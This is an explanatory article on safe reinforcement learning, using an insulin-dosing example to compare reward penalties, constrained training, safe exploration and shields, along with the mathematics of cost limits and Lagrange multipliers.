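# Safe reinforcement learning with constraints and shields

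## Why a learned policy needs safety limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each action, the program's surroundings change and it receives a reward, a number that rates what happened. Over many attempts, it learns to favour decisions that bring more reward. The method became famous through board games such as Go, and researchers have since tried it in driving, manufacturing, finance and medicine, where a bad trial can hurt somebody. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that puts limits on such harm. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) define its goal as maximising total reward while satisfying safety constraints, both during and after training.

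### A dosing controller

Insulin dosing is a convenient example for learning the vocabulary. People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that controls blood glucose, so they have to supply it themselves. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages health over the years, while too much causes hypoglycemia (a "low"), which comes on quickly and can end in coma or death. A wearable monitor can measure glucose every five minutes and a pump can deliver insulin, but they need a rule to turn readings into doses. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained such a rule on simulated patients in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*.

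The *state* is the information the controller has when it chooses a dose. Fox and colleagues used the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 of each. The *action* is the next dose. Their *reward* is the negative of a risk score, which is the same for a glucose of 70 mg/dL as for one of 280, so the reward drops much faster when glucose falls too low than when it climbs too high. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

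A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ after action a in state s, the reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The next state may depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include the dosing history, because a reading of 120 mg/dL means something different when a large dose is still acting in the body. Even four hours of history omits a lunch that the patient has not announced, and the sensor is noisy. Fox and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a *partially observable* MDP, in which the controller has only incomplete, noisy information about the true state.

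Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Fox and colleagues chose a γ of 0.99, so with five-minute steps, a reward five hours away still counts for a little over half as much as an immediate one. The expectation, E, is the part that matters for safety, because it makes J an average. A policy can score well on J while occasionally doing harm, if its rewards the rest of the time are high enough to compensate.

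The controller starts without knowing the transition probabilities, so it has to learn what doses do by giving them. *Exploration* means trying actions whose effect is uncertain, and *exploitation* means taking the action that looks best so far. In a simulator, a terrible overdose only requires a restart. Even there, Fox and colleagues gave up on one method that needs a fixed menu of doses because they could not find a menu that covered the day's needs and left room for exploration, given how dangerous a large dose at the wrong time can be.

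*Deployment* begins when training ends and the finished policy is put to use, usually with its randomness switched off. Harm during training comes mostly from exploration. In deployment, the policy may cause harm because it learned a risky behaviour that earns high reward on average, or because it meets a state it rarely encountered in training. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) state in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning gives no safety guarantee in either phase, and that penalising unsafe actions does not provide one.

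### What a penalty does

Most people would nevertheless try penalising harm first. Let c(s, a) be a *cost*, a separate signal that measures harm, say 1 for every low and 0 otherwise. The agent then trains on r − λc instead of the reward r, where λ is the penalty per unit of harm. The learning algorithm stays the same.

In an invented example of what goes wrong, a controller makes four dosing decisions for a patient with high glucose. A standard dose gains 1 hour in range (glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL) and never causes a low. A strong dose gains 3 hours on average but has an independent 5% chance of causing a low each time. After a low, staff treat the patient and the episode continues. The chance of at least one low during the episode must not exceed 10%. There is no discounting. Könighofer and colleagues use a similar four-step problem.

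With a penalty of p hours per low, the strong dose is worth 3 − 0.05p and the standard dose is worth 1. The two are equal at p = 40. The table gives the totals for one penalty below 40 and one above it.

| Strong doses out of four | Average hours gained | Chance of any low | Total at a penalty of 30 | Total at a penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 6 | 5% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
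| 2 | 8 | 9.75% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 14.3% | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 18.5% | 6.0 | 2.0 |

With a penalty below 40, the strong dose is best at every decision, and the patient runs a risk of 18.5%, nearly twice the limit. With a penalty above 40, the strong dose is never best, and the patient gets 4 hours at no risk, although the limit would have allowed more. Two strong and two standard doses would gain 8 hours at a risk of 9.75%, but no penalty makes that plan the only best one. At a penalty of exactly 40, every row of the table comes to 4, so the penalised reward does not distinguish the permitted plans from the forbidden ones.

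The number 40 also depends on facts that the designer does not have. Suppose the designer trusts the figure of 0.05 and sets the penalty at 45 to be safe. If the strong dose in fact causes a low with probability 0.04, the break-even penalty is 50, so the policy always chooses the strong dose and the chance of a low in the episode is 15%. The policy then breaks the limit because the drug is safer than the designer assumed. If the probability is 0.05 but the strong dose gains 4 hours instead of 3, the break-even penalty rises to 60, and the extra reward again outweighs the penalty. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the right coefficients generally depend on the transition probabilities, which reinforcement learning assumes are not known in advance.

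The jump from always to never also occurs in other simple problems. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some level ε. If sin x is instead added to the objective as a penalty, any coefficient under 1 gives x = π/2, the same answer as with no limit. Any coefficient over 1 gives x = 0, which keeps sin x lower than necessary at a large loss in the objective. The true answer, arcsin ε, lies in between, and no coefficient reaches it. Convex problems do have a right coefficient, though it may be hard to find, but neural network training is rarely convex.

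Sequential decisions bring a further obstacle, because weighting the rewards may not be enough to enforce a constraint. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a place between them. Tossing a coin at every step solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards can ensure that the agent learns a policy that meets the requirement. *ReLOAD* (2023) explains why under the heading "The Scalarization Fallacy". A problem with constraints may have only optimal policies that randomise, but folding the constraint into the reward turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy that takes the same action every time in a given state.

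*ReLOAD* allows one exception, for limits at the extreme end of what is possible, and this probably accounts for much of the disagreement in the field. *ROSARL* (2023) takes the opposite side, arguing that researchers should look for a better reward function and do without the second signal. Its experiments produced agents that solved their tasks while avoiding unsafe states, but avoiding unsafe states altogether is an extreme limit. In the dosing example, too, any penalty above 40 brings the lows to zero, but a penalty cannot express the limit of 10%. *ROSARL* also warns that too small a penalty leaves the behaviour unsafe and that too large a one can slow learning.

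### Penalties in practice

Experiments show the same trade-off, though less neatly. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) tested a range of coefficients on five simulated control tasks. Values of 0.1 and below often gave high reward but many violations, while values from 1 to 100 usually gave fewer violations but poor reward. No single value suited all the tasks. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone with a reward for arriving and a penalty for collisions. In one test, the drone learned to avoid collisions only after many had occurred. In another, with wind, it settled on the shortest and narrowest path, where the risk of hitting a building was relatively high.

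When data is limited, a learned policy can be unsafe however heavily the reward penalises unsafe outcomes. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) ran 200 simulated trials in which a standard algorithm revised a patient's mealtime insulin using records of earlier days. The reward penalised episodes of low blood sugar, but the algorithm still often returned a treatment policy that caused more of them than the one it replaced. It could only estimate how each policy would perform from finite data, and it did not check whether the estimate was good enough to act on. This was one algorithm in one simulator, so the frequency may not generalise, but the mechanism is not specific to diabetes.

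Glucose controllers show how a reward can encourage unsafe behavior. Fox and colleagues used a risk score that makes every reward negative, so a controller gets the highest total by ending the episode immediately, which it can do by driving glucose to a dangerous level. To cancel that incentive, they added a penalty of 100,000 for glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared four hand-made reward schemes and got times in range of 75, 88, 86 and 93%, with the lowest coming from the scheme with by far the harshest penalties. Time in range does not measure how the remaining time divides between highs and lows, which matters more for safety. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) tried the simplest reward, 1 in range and 0 outside, and the resulting controllers sometimes failed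 to bring glucose down after meals.

Designers still largely set reward values by hand. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a diabetes testbed whose reward includes a bonus of 0.2 for glucose between 90 and 140 mg/dL, a penalty of 0.005 times the size of each insulin bolus, another penalty when a bolus follows too soon after the last, and several more terms. A terminal penalty grows with the time left in the episode, so that ending early is always worse. Each of these numbers is a guess that somebody has to check by training again. Ramirez and colleagues report that adjusting a penalty took seven full training runs to bring a neural network to a required sparsity of 50%, while a constrained method took one. If a controller learned on patients, the extra runs would include episodes of low blood glucose.

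Their other complaint is that a penalty is harder for a hospital to oversee than a limit. An ethics board can read, dispute and check a limit of 10%. A penalty of 45 hours per low doesn't specify an acceptable level, and a developer who lowers it to 35 relaxes the safety requirement in a way that looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues do not object to penalties for soft preferences, such as a mild wish for fewer injections, or to the classical penalty method, which penalizes only the amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit. But according to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth version of this penalty, such as the squared excess, typically matches the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity, and large coefficients amplify the noise in training and can make the policy overly cautious.

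However, a stated limit does not help if it measures the wrong thing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a simulated insulin task whose reward prioritises the cost of insulin and hospital visits. A policy optimised for this reward saves money but does not minimise the patient's overall health risk. A cap on spending would have done no better, so someone still has to decide which harm to limit.

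### Three places for a limit

Könighofer and colleagues divide safe reinforcement learning into shaping the reward, adding a second cost function, and blocking unsafe actions while the system runs. If we set aside reward shaping and treat harm during learning as a separate problem, a designer can put a limit in three places.

*Constraining training* keeps reward and cost separate. The designer sets the limit directly, such as a 10% chance of a low, and the training procedure searches for the policy with the most reward among those that meet it. Many such procedures still weight cost with a Lagrange multiplier, but they adjust the weight during training instead of fixing it beforehand. The final policy should respect the limit, but the policies tried during training may well have broken it. The limit also usually applies to an average over episodes, so it does not guarantee anything about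 a particular patient on a particular night.

*Restricting exploration* limits the harm done during learning. In the dosing example, the learner isn't given the 0.05 probability that a strong dose causes a low. It can estimate this probability only by giving strong doses, and a hundred of them would cause about five lows. Safe exploration methods keep this harm within a stated limit. They may start from a cautious dosing rule that clinicians already trust and depart from it only as evidence comes in, or hand control to a simple backup policy when the learner nears an unsafe state. These restrictions slow learning, and some good treatments may stay undiscovered because the learner was never allowed to try them.

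*Shielding* leaves the policy unchanged and puts a separate component between it and the patient. This shield uses a model of the environment to check each action before it takes effect, then blocks or replaces those it classes as unsafe. In the example, it might allow two strong doses and block a third, however much reward the policy predicts for it. A shield can work during training and in deployment, and it doesn't require information about how the policy chooses actions. However, its protection depends on the accuracy of the model. If the model puts the chance of a low at 0.05 per strong dose and the patient's actual chance is 0.15, the shield will still allow two strong doses, which together carry a risk of about 28%.

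## Stating the safety limit

Someone has to write a safety limit as a formula before a designer can build it into training, exploration or a shield. The dosing example limited the chance of at least one low in four decisions to 10%. A hospital might instead want to limit the average number of lows, the size of any one dose, or the harm to the patients who fare worst. A policy can satisfy one of these limits and badly break another.

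### Six forms of limit

In the table, c is the cost of one step, C is the total cost of an episode, B is a set of bad states, and φ is a rule about the order of events. Someone must choose the thresholds d and δ.

| Form | Formula | Medical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d | Patients have at most 0.10 lows each on average |
| Cap at every step | c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d for every t | No single dose exceeds a fixed maximum |
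| Probability of ever reaching a bad state | P(sₜ ∈ B for some t) ≤ δ | At most 10% of patients have a low |
| Certainty of never reaching it | P(sₜ ∈ B for some t) = 0 | No patient has a low |
| Conditional value at risk | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | The worst-off 5% of patients average at most one low each |
| Rule over time | P(φ holds) ≥ 1 − δ | After a low reading, the pump stops at the next step |

Most research limits expected total cost. A *constrained MDP* is an MDP with this kind of limit, so the policy must maximise reward while keeping its expected total cost below d. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this approach partly to convenience. Cost adds up over an episode just as reward does, so the same mathematics covers both.

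A cap at every step allows no exceptions. Kushwaha and colleagues give dose limits in radiotherapy and drug treatment as examples. Software can easily enforce a cap on the dose itself by reducing any larger dose to the maximum. Capping the dose's effect on the patient is much harder because blood glucose, for example, also depends on meals and chance.

Limiting the probability of ever reaching a bad state suits events that must stay rare, such as death or critical failure in intensive care. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a weaker condition, under which each step taken alone is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Four strong doses can each meet a limit of 5% per step but together carry a risk of 18.5%. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If each had an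 independent 1% chance of causing a low, the chance of at least one low that day would be 94%.

If δ is zero, a plan must be certain to be safe. In the dosing example, only the plan with four standard doses meets this requirement, and no plan would if standard doses carried even a tiny risk.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst fraction α of episodes. Kushwaha and colleagues recommend it when the expected number of adverse events looks acceptable but a few patients may suffer severely. CVaR usually breaks the linear structure of a constrained MDP, so it needs specialised algorithms.

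### Which limits imply others

Wachi and colleagues compare seven forms of limit, CVaR not among them, and prove which can stand in for which. One of their proofs connects counting lows with the chance of having any. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, and that sum is the expected number of events:

P(at least one low) ≤ Σ P(low at step t) = E[number of lows]

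Four strong doses give 0.20 expected lows and an 18.5% chance of at least one. Two strong doses give 0.10 expected lows and a 9.75% chance. Limiting expected lows to 0.10 guarantees that the chance of any low is at most 10%. The expected number of lows is close to the chance of at least one because few patients in the example have a second low.

Limiting the chance of any low does not impose the same limit on the expected number of lows, because further lows after a patient's first do not affect that chance. A policy under the 10% limit could give two strong doses and then, if either caused a low, make the last two strong as well. The chance of any low stays at 9.75% and the average gain rises from 8 hours to 8.4, but the extra risk falls entirely on patients who have just had a low. Expected lows rise to 0.11, so a limit of 0.10 on the expected number would forbid this policy. Mestres, Gabbita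 and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that a suitable cost can make a cumulative limit imply a probability limit, but that the two are not equivalent.

If a designer assigns a cost of 1 to the first low and nothing to later ones, the expected cost without discounting equals the chance of any low. The state then needs a flag that records whether a low has already happened, and the policy again has no reason to protect a patient after the first one.

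The inequality depends on every low having a cost of at least 1, so it can fail with a graded cost, such as minutes below 70 mg/dL. If the limit is an average of 14 minutes a day, about 1% of the time, the limit would be met even if every patient spent 14 minutes low every day, which makes the chance of a low 100%. The limit does restrict long lows, because at most 10% of patients can spend 140 minutes or more a day below 70 mg/dL.

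A limit on average time can still keep the chance of any low to 10% if it is strict enough. With five-minute readings, any low counts for at least five minutes, so the average must stay under half a minute a day. Paternain and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected share of time in bad states must not exceed δ/N, where δ is the allowed chance of entering any bad state and N is the number of steps in an episode. For a day of 288 steps, that is 0.035%. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same threshold and scores bad states 1 and all others 0. A policy that meets such a strict limit may not exist. Paternain and colleagues guarantee one only where some policy already keeps the chance of any low in the day to 0.035%.

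A limit can also apply to each patient's total instead of the average, for example "no patient has more than one low". Wachi and colleagues turn this into a cap at every step by tracking how many more lows are allowed. A patient who has had no lows may have one at the next step, and a patient who has had one may have no more. In the dosing example, the best policy under this rule gives strong doses until the first low and standard doses afterwards. It gains 11.4 hours on average. No patient has two lows, but 18.5% have one, so a limit that holds for every patient can still allow a risk of a low well above 10%.

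### What an average can hide

An average of 0.10 lows per patient may mean that 10% of patients have one low each and the rest have none, or that 5% have two each and the rest have none. A limit on expected lows does not distinguish these cases. CVaR, here the average among the worst-off 5% of patients, is one low in the first case and two in the second. A CVaR limit also limits the overall average to the same value, since the worst-off patients cannot average fewer lows than patients as a whole.

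Both limits also average over different kinds of patient. Suppose that nine patients in ten have a 2% chance of a low after each strong dose and one in ten has a 32% chance, which still averages 5%. Two strong doses give 0.10 expected lows per patient and an overall 8.9% chance of any low. Both limits hold, but the sensitive patients have a 54% chance of at least one low. Replacing the count with a probability doesn't help, because the probability is also an average over patients. The designer would need a separate limit for sensitive patients and a way to recognise them before the first dose.

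### What discounting does to a limit

Many algorithms discount costs as well as rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and five-minute steps, a low one hour ahead counts for 89% of a low now, and a low one day ahead counts for about 5.5%. A policy that is certain to cause a low after 19 hours and 10 minutes therefore meets a discounted limit of 0.10. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) warn in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can lower its discounted cost by pushing violations into the future.

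*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) shows what a discounted limit means when harm can occur only once in an episode. The limit applies to a weighted average of the chances of harm within one step, two steps, three steps and so on, where each weight is the previous one multiplied by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, half the weight falls on periods shorter than six hours. A clinician who reads "discounted cost at most 0.10" as "at most 10% of patients come to harm" may therefore underestimate the risk of harm overnight.

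A stricter threshold restores the guarantee up to a chosen time. Paternain and colleagues proved that if the discounted cost is at most γᵀδ, the chance of harm up to step T stays below δ. For one day and a 10% limit, that threshold is 0.0055, about one-eighteenth of 0.10. The policy must then keep the chance of an immediate low to about half a percent, which may rule out useful treatment early in the day.

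Discounting depends on the number of steps, not the number of hours. In the four-dose example, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a low after the last dose 97% of its undiscounted weight. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) relies on this when it replaces a probability limit with a discounted one. It argues that the discounted limit is conservative if episodes are short and the discount factor is close enough to 1, though it calls part of the argument heuristic.

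Limits on how often something happens also need to be converted to discounted thresholds. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) multiplies the permitted rate by (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps. In a long task with a discount factor of 0.99, a permitted rate of 10% becomes a threshold of 10. The formula assumes that dangerous steps are spread evenly over time, but periods of low glucose may not be. For a one-day episode, a permitted rate of 1% allows about 14 minutes below 70 mg/dL and becomes a threshold of 0.94. If the episode starts at 8 a.m. and the patient's glucose falls below 70 mg/dL at 4 a.m. the next day, it can stay there for 55 minutes without exceeding that threshold. For episodes of fixed length, the simplest fix is to leave the cost undiscounted, which the definition used by Goodall and colleagues allows because it gives cost its own discount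 factor.

### Rules about the order of events

Some clinical rules concern the order of events, which a running total of cost expresses badly. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a notation for such rules that adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not": G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until). The formula G(¬low) means that glucose is never low. G(low → X stopped) means that whenever glucose is low, the pump is stopped at the next step.

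Goodall and colleagues distinguish safety rules from *liveness* rules, which require something good to happen eventually. A policy's violation of a safety rule is evident after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can undo it. "Glucose eventually returns to range" is a liveness rule, because however long glucose has been high, it may still come down. Adding a deadline makes this a safety rule. If glucose must return within two hours and is read every five minutes, 24 consecutive high readings after the first prove a violation.

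Every safety rule in LTL has a *monitor*, a small state machine that reads the events and stores only what it needs to check the rule. The pump rule needs three monitor states: nothing is pending, the pump must be stopped at the next step, or the policy has broken the rule. The designer adds the monitor's state to the patient's state, which gives a larger MDP. In that MDP, the chance of keeping the rule is 1 minus the chance of ever reaching the "broken" state. The designer can therefore treat a rule about sequence as a limit on reaching a bad state, and assign a cost of 1 to entering it. A shield can use the same monitor to decide which actions to block.

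*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli) uses a richer logic that allows one statement about probability inside another. It can express a requirement such as "with probability at least 95%, the patient's risk of death never rises above 1%". A plain limit on the chance of death, judged at admission, would let some patients reach a very high risk as long as the overall chance stayed low.

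### From a clinical rule to a cost function

The requirement "few patients should go low overnight" leaves the designer several decisions. A single reading under 70 mg/dL may be sensor noise, so the designer might assign a cost only on the third such reading in a row, which means adding a counter to the state. Insulin given just before the episode ends can cause a low afterwards, and a policy that incurs no cost for that low will learn to ignore it, so the cost must cover the time until the last dose has worn off. The designer must also decide whether to assign a cost to only the first low or to each one, and must set the threshold.

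The threshold is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable for the benefit. Clinicians, patients and the people who oversee the treatment should set it, because a developer has no special knowledge of what a low means to the person who has it. The developer can show what patients would gain from each choice. In the dosing example, with the number of strong doses fixed in advance, raising the limit from 10% to 20% adds four hours in range. A patient who lives alone might reasonably refuse that trade, while another might accept it.

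Too much insulin causes low glucose and too little causes high glucose, so one limit is not enough. A policy can meet any limit on lows by giving no insulin, and only the reward then discourages high glucose, without guaranteeing any limit on it. Adding low and high minutes into a single cost treats them as equally harmful. A limit of 30% of the day out of range would accept seven hours below 70 mg/dL, which is far more dangerous than seven hours slightly above 180. Weighting low minutes more heavily brings back the problem of choosing a penalty.

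Setting two separate limits avoids this. One might require at least a 90% chance of never going low, and the other at least a 95% chance of never going dangerously high. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this combination *multi-objective avoidance*. They report that existing methods often merge the limits into one weighted cost or handle them one after another, which can make the policy too cautious.

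Two limits may also conflict. In the dosing example, no plan gains 9 hours on average while keeping the chance of a low to 10%. A training algorithm given both requirements has no solution, so somebody has to decide which to relax.

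## Training a policy under a cost limit

The mathematics of limits on expected total cost is old and fairly complete, and Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the usual reference. If a model is small and its transition probabilities are known, a designer can compute the best permitted policy without any learning. Training a neural network is a trial-and-error search for the same policy, and the ways it can fail to find that policy are easiest to understand from the small case.

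### Computing the best policy directly

The direct method works with how often a policy takes each action in each state. With a discount factor γ, this frequency is

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The designer then solves the following problem, in which ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s and no x may be negative:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

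and Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every s

The last line ensures that the policy acts in a state only as often as patients start or arrive there. Every line is a weighted sum of the unknown frequencies, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve for a moderate number of states. The probability of taking an action in a state is then that action's share of the state's total frequency. Kushwaha and colleagues give the same programme but leave out the division by 1 − γ. With a discount factor of 0.99, a designer who copied their version would allow a hundred times the intended cost.

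The four-dose example has no discounting, so the only unknown is the expected number of strong doses, n, between 0 and 4. The patient gains 4 + 2n hours in range and has 0.05n expected lows. A limit of 0.10 expected lows caps n at 2, so the largest possible gain is 8 hours.

If the limit were 0.12, the answer would be n = 2.4. A policy that fixes its doses in advance can give two strong doses or three, but not 2.4. The best policy gives two strong doses and one standard dose, then makes the remaining dose strong with 40% probability, for an average gain of 8.8 hours.

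Constrained problems need very little of this randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run average cost, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar result for discounted costs. With a single limit on lows, randomising in one state is enough. A clinician who dislikes choosing a dose at random could choose the standard dose every time, but in this example the patient would spend 0.8 fewer hours in range.

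### Putting a price on cost

Most realistic problems have too many states for a linear programme, and the transition probabilities are unknown. Training methods therefore usually move the limit into the objective, with a Lagrange multiplier λ as the price of each unit of cost:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

J_C(π) is the expected total cost of policy π. For a fixed λ, maximising L is the same as maximising the penalised reward r − λc.

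The maximum of L is never lower than the best reward a policy can earn within the limit, because the second term is zero or positive for any policy that meets the limit. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on that reward, and the *dual problem* is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. In the dosing example, with a limit of 0.10 expected lows, the bounds are as follows.

| λ (hours per low) | Strong doses that maximise L | Maximum of L (hours) |
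|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 20 | 4 | 10 |
| 40 | any number | 8 |
| 60 | 0 | 10 |

The lowest bound is 8 hours, which is also what the best permitted policy achieves. The difference between the two is called the *duality gap*, and here it is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that constrained MDPs have no duality gap under three conditions: rewards and costs are bounded, some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), and the designer can choose any probabilities for the actions in each state. Altman had already shown that, for models with a countable number of states, two linear programmes for the constrained problem have the same optimal value under suitable conditions.

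The proof uses the curve of best achievable reward against the cost limit. For the best policies under any two limits, there is a third policy whose state-action frequencies are halfway between theirs, so it earns the average of their rewards at the average of their costs. The curve therefore never bends upwards, and λ is its slope at the chosen limit. In the dosing example, the curve is the straight line 4 + 40d for limits d up to 0.20, so relaxing the limit by 0.01 gains the patient 0.4 hours. The slope is constant over this range, so λ = 40 fits every limit between 0 and 0.20.

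Slater's condition excludes a limit of zero lows, which people often want. Costs are never negative, so no policy can be strictly below that limit, and this theorem does not apply.

The theorem also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. A hospital might instead want the limit to hold for the worst case in a range of possible patients. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of this with a nonzero gap. The gap is zero when the range contains only one set of probabilities.

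A neural network cannot represent every policy, so it does not meet the third condition. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and ε is how far the network's action probabilities may be from those of the policy it should imitate. When γ is 0.99, this expression equals 100ε. They also point out that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network cannot choose between a strong and a standard dose with equal probability, because a bell curve centred between them mostly produces doses in between.

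A test of the theory used a small grid where an agent could reach its goal by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When an exact path-finding algorithm found the best policy for each penalty weight, the duality gap effectively vanished. The gap shrank more slowly with a single learning step per weight. Coarser policies, which treated neighbouring squares as one, had larger gaps, and the coarsest never learned to reach the goal.

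### Adjusting the price during training

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so training adjusts it. The multiplier usually starts at zero. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates its average cost. It improves the policy on the reward r − λc and then changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (estimated cost − d))

Here η is a step size. Cost above the limit raises the price, and cost below it lowers the price, though never below zero.

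The simplest version fully optimizes the policy for the current multiplier before changing the multiplier. That takes a full training run per round, so practical algorithms update both as training proceeds, changing the multiplier more slowly. *SGPC* (2026) describes the usual setup for algorithms that reuse stored experience. One network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost, then the algorithm alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier.

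In the dosing example, suppose λ starts at 5, η is 100, and the learner finds the best policy for each value of λ.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Expected lows | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | four strong doses | 0.20 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | four strong doses | 0.20 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | four strong doses | 0.20 | 35 |
| 4 | 35 | four strong doses | 0.20 | 45 |
| 5 | 45 | four standard doses | 0 | 35 |
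| 6 | 35 | four strong doses | 0.20 | 45 |

From round 4 on, the learner alternates between always and never giving the strong dose. Over each pair of rounds, expected lows average 0.10 and the gain averages 8 hours, which is the right answer, but no single round's policy achieves it. If training stops after an even-numbered round, the hospital gets a policy with twice the permitted lows, and if it stops after round 5, the policy is needlessly cautious. A smaller η makes λ swing less around 40, but the policy still switches between the two extremes.

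The bound in Paternain and colleagues' theorem applies to the value of the dual problem, not to the policy the learner has at the end, although they call the result convergence to the optimal solution. Two years later, the same four researchers (Calvo-Fullana and colleagues) proved that, if the multiplier keeps updating forever, the actions taken satisfy the limits in the long run and earn close to the best possible reward. They also showed that one cannot in general stop the process and assume that the current policy is near-optimal. The problem disappears when only one policy is best at the multiplier's final value, but they expect ties between policies to be widespread, because constrained problems often need randomised policies, which ordinary MDPs never need.

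In a monitoring problem where an agent must spend a third of its time in each of two regions, none of the learned policies met the requirement on its own, but their average over time did. When the policy learned in small steps, it also reacted late to changes in the multiplier. The multiplier crossed its critical value after about 382,000 runs, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. In the meantime, violations continued and the multiplier rose higher than necessary.

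If the cost limit is zero, the estimated cost can never be below it, so the multiplier can never fall, and one unlucky batch raises it permanently.

### Damping the oscillation

Neural network policies change gradually, so they usually swing slowly between extremes instead of jumping. Suppose the dosing policy gives a strong dose with probability p at each decision. Learning raises p while the multiplier λ is below 40 and lowers it while λ is above 40. The multiplier rises while p is above 0.5 and falls while p is below 0.5. With very small steps, the pair circles the solution, p = 0.5 and λ = 40, without reaching it.

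Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The usual multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Engineers call this integral control, and it tends to oscillate. They commonly add a proportional term, which reacts to the present error, and a derivative term, which reacts to its rate of change. Stooke and colleagues did the same with the multiplier:

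λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running total of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. Each of the three K values sets the strength of one term. When K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary update.

In the dosing example, the proportional term raises the penalty as soon as p goes above one half, before the running total has grown. The circle becomes an inward spiral that ends at p = 0.5, a policy that meets the limit. This works only because p changes gradually. A learner that jumps to the best policy for each penalty would still alternate between extremes.

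*ReLOAD* is a *last-iterate* method, meaning it is designed so that the final policy itself approaches the solution. It uses "optimistic" updates, which are calculated as if the latest change in the gradient will continue. For the multiplier, this amounts to using a proportional and an integral term of equal strength.

Another last-iterate approach gives the policy a small bonus for acting randomly. The best policy then changes smoothly with λ instead of jumping. In the dosing example, it gives strong doses exactly half the time when λ is 40. In general, the bonus moves the solution slightly away from the true optimum.

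Averaging over policies is the oldest remedy. The designer saves every policy produced during training and picks one at random for each episode. In the dosing example, half the patients would get four strong doses and half would get none. The expected number of lows is 0.10 per patient, but each patient in the first half has an 18.5% chance of a low, while the others have no risk. Under the limit, this lottery is equivalent to giving everyone two strong doses. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues object that storing every network from a long training run is rarely feasible, and that averaging the networks' weights does not average their behaviour.

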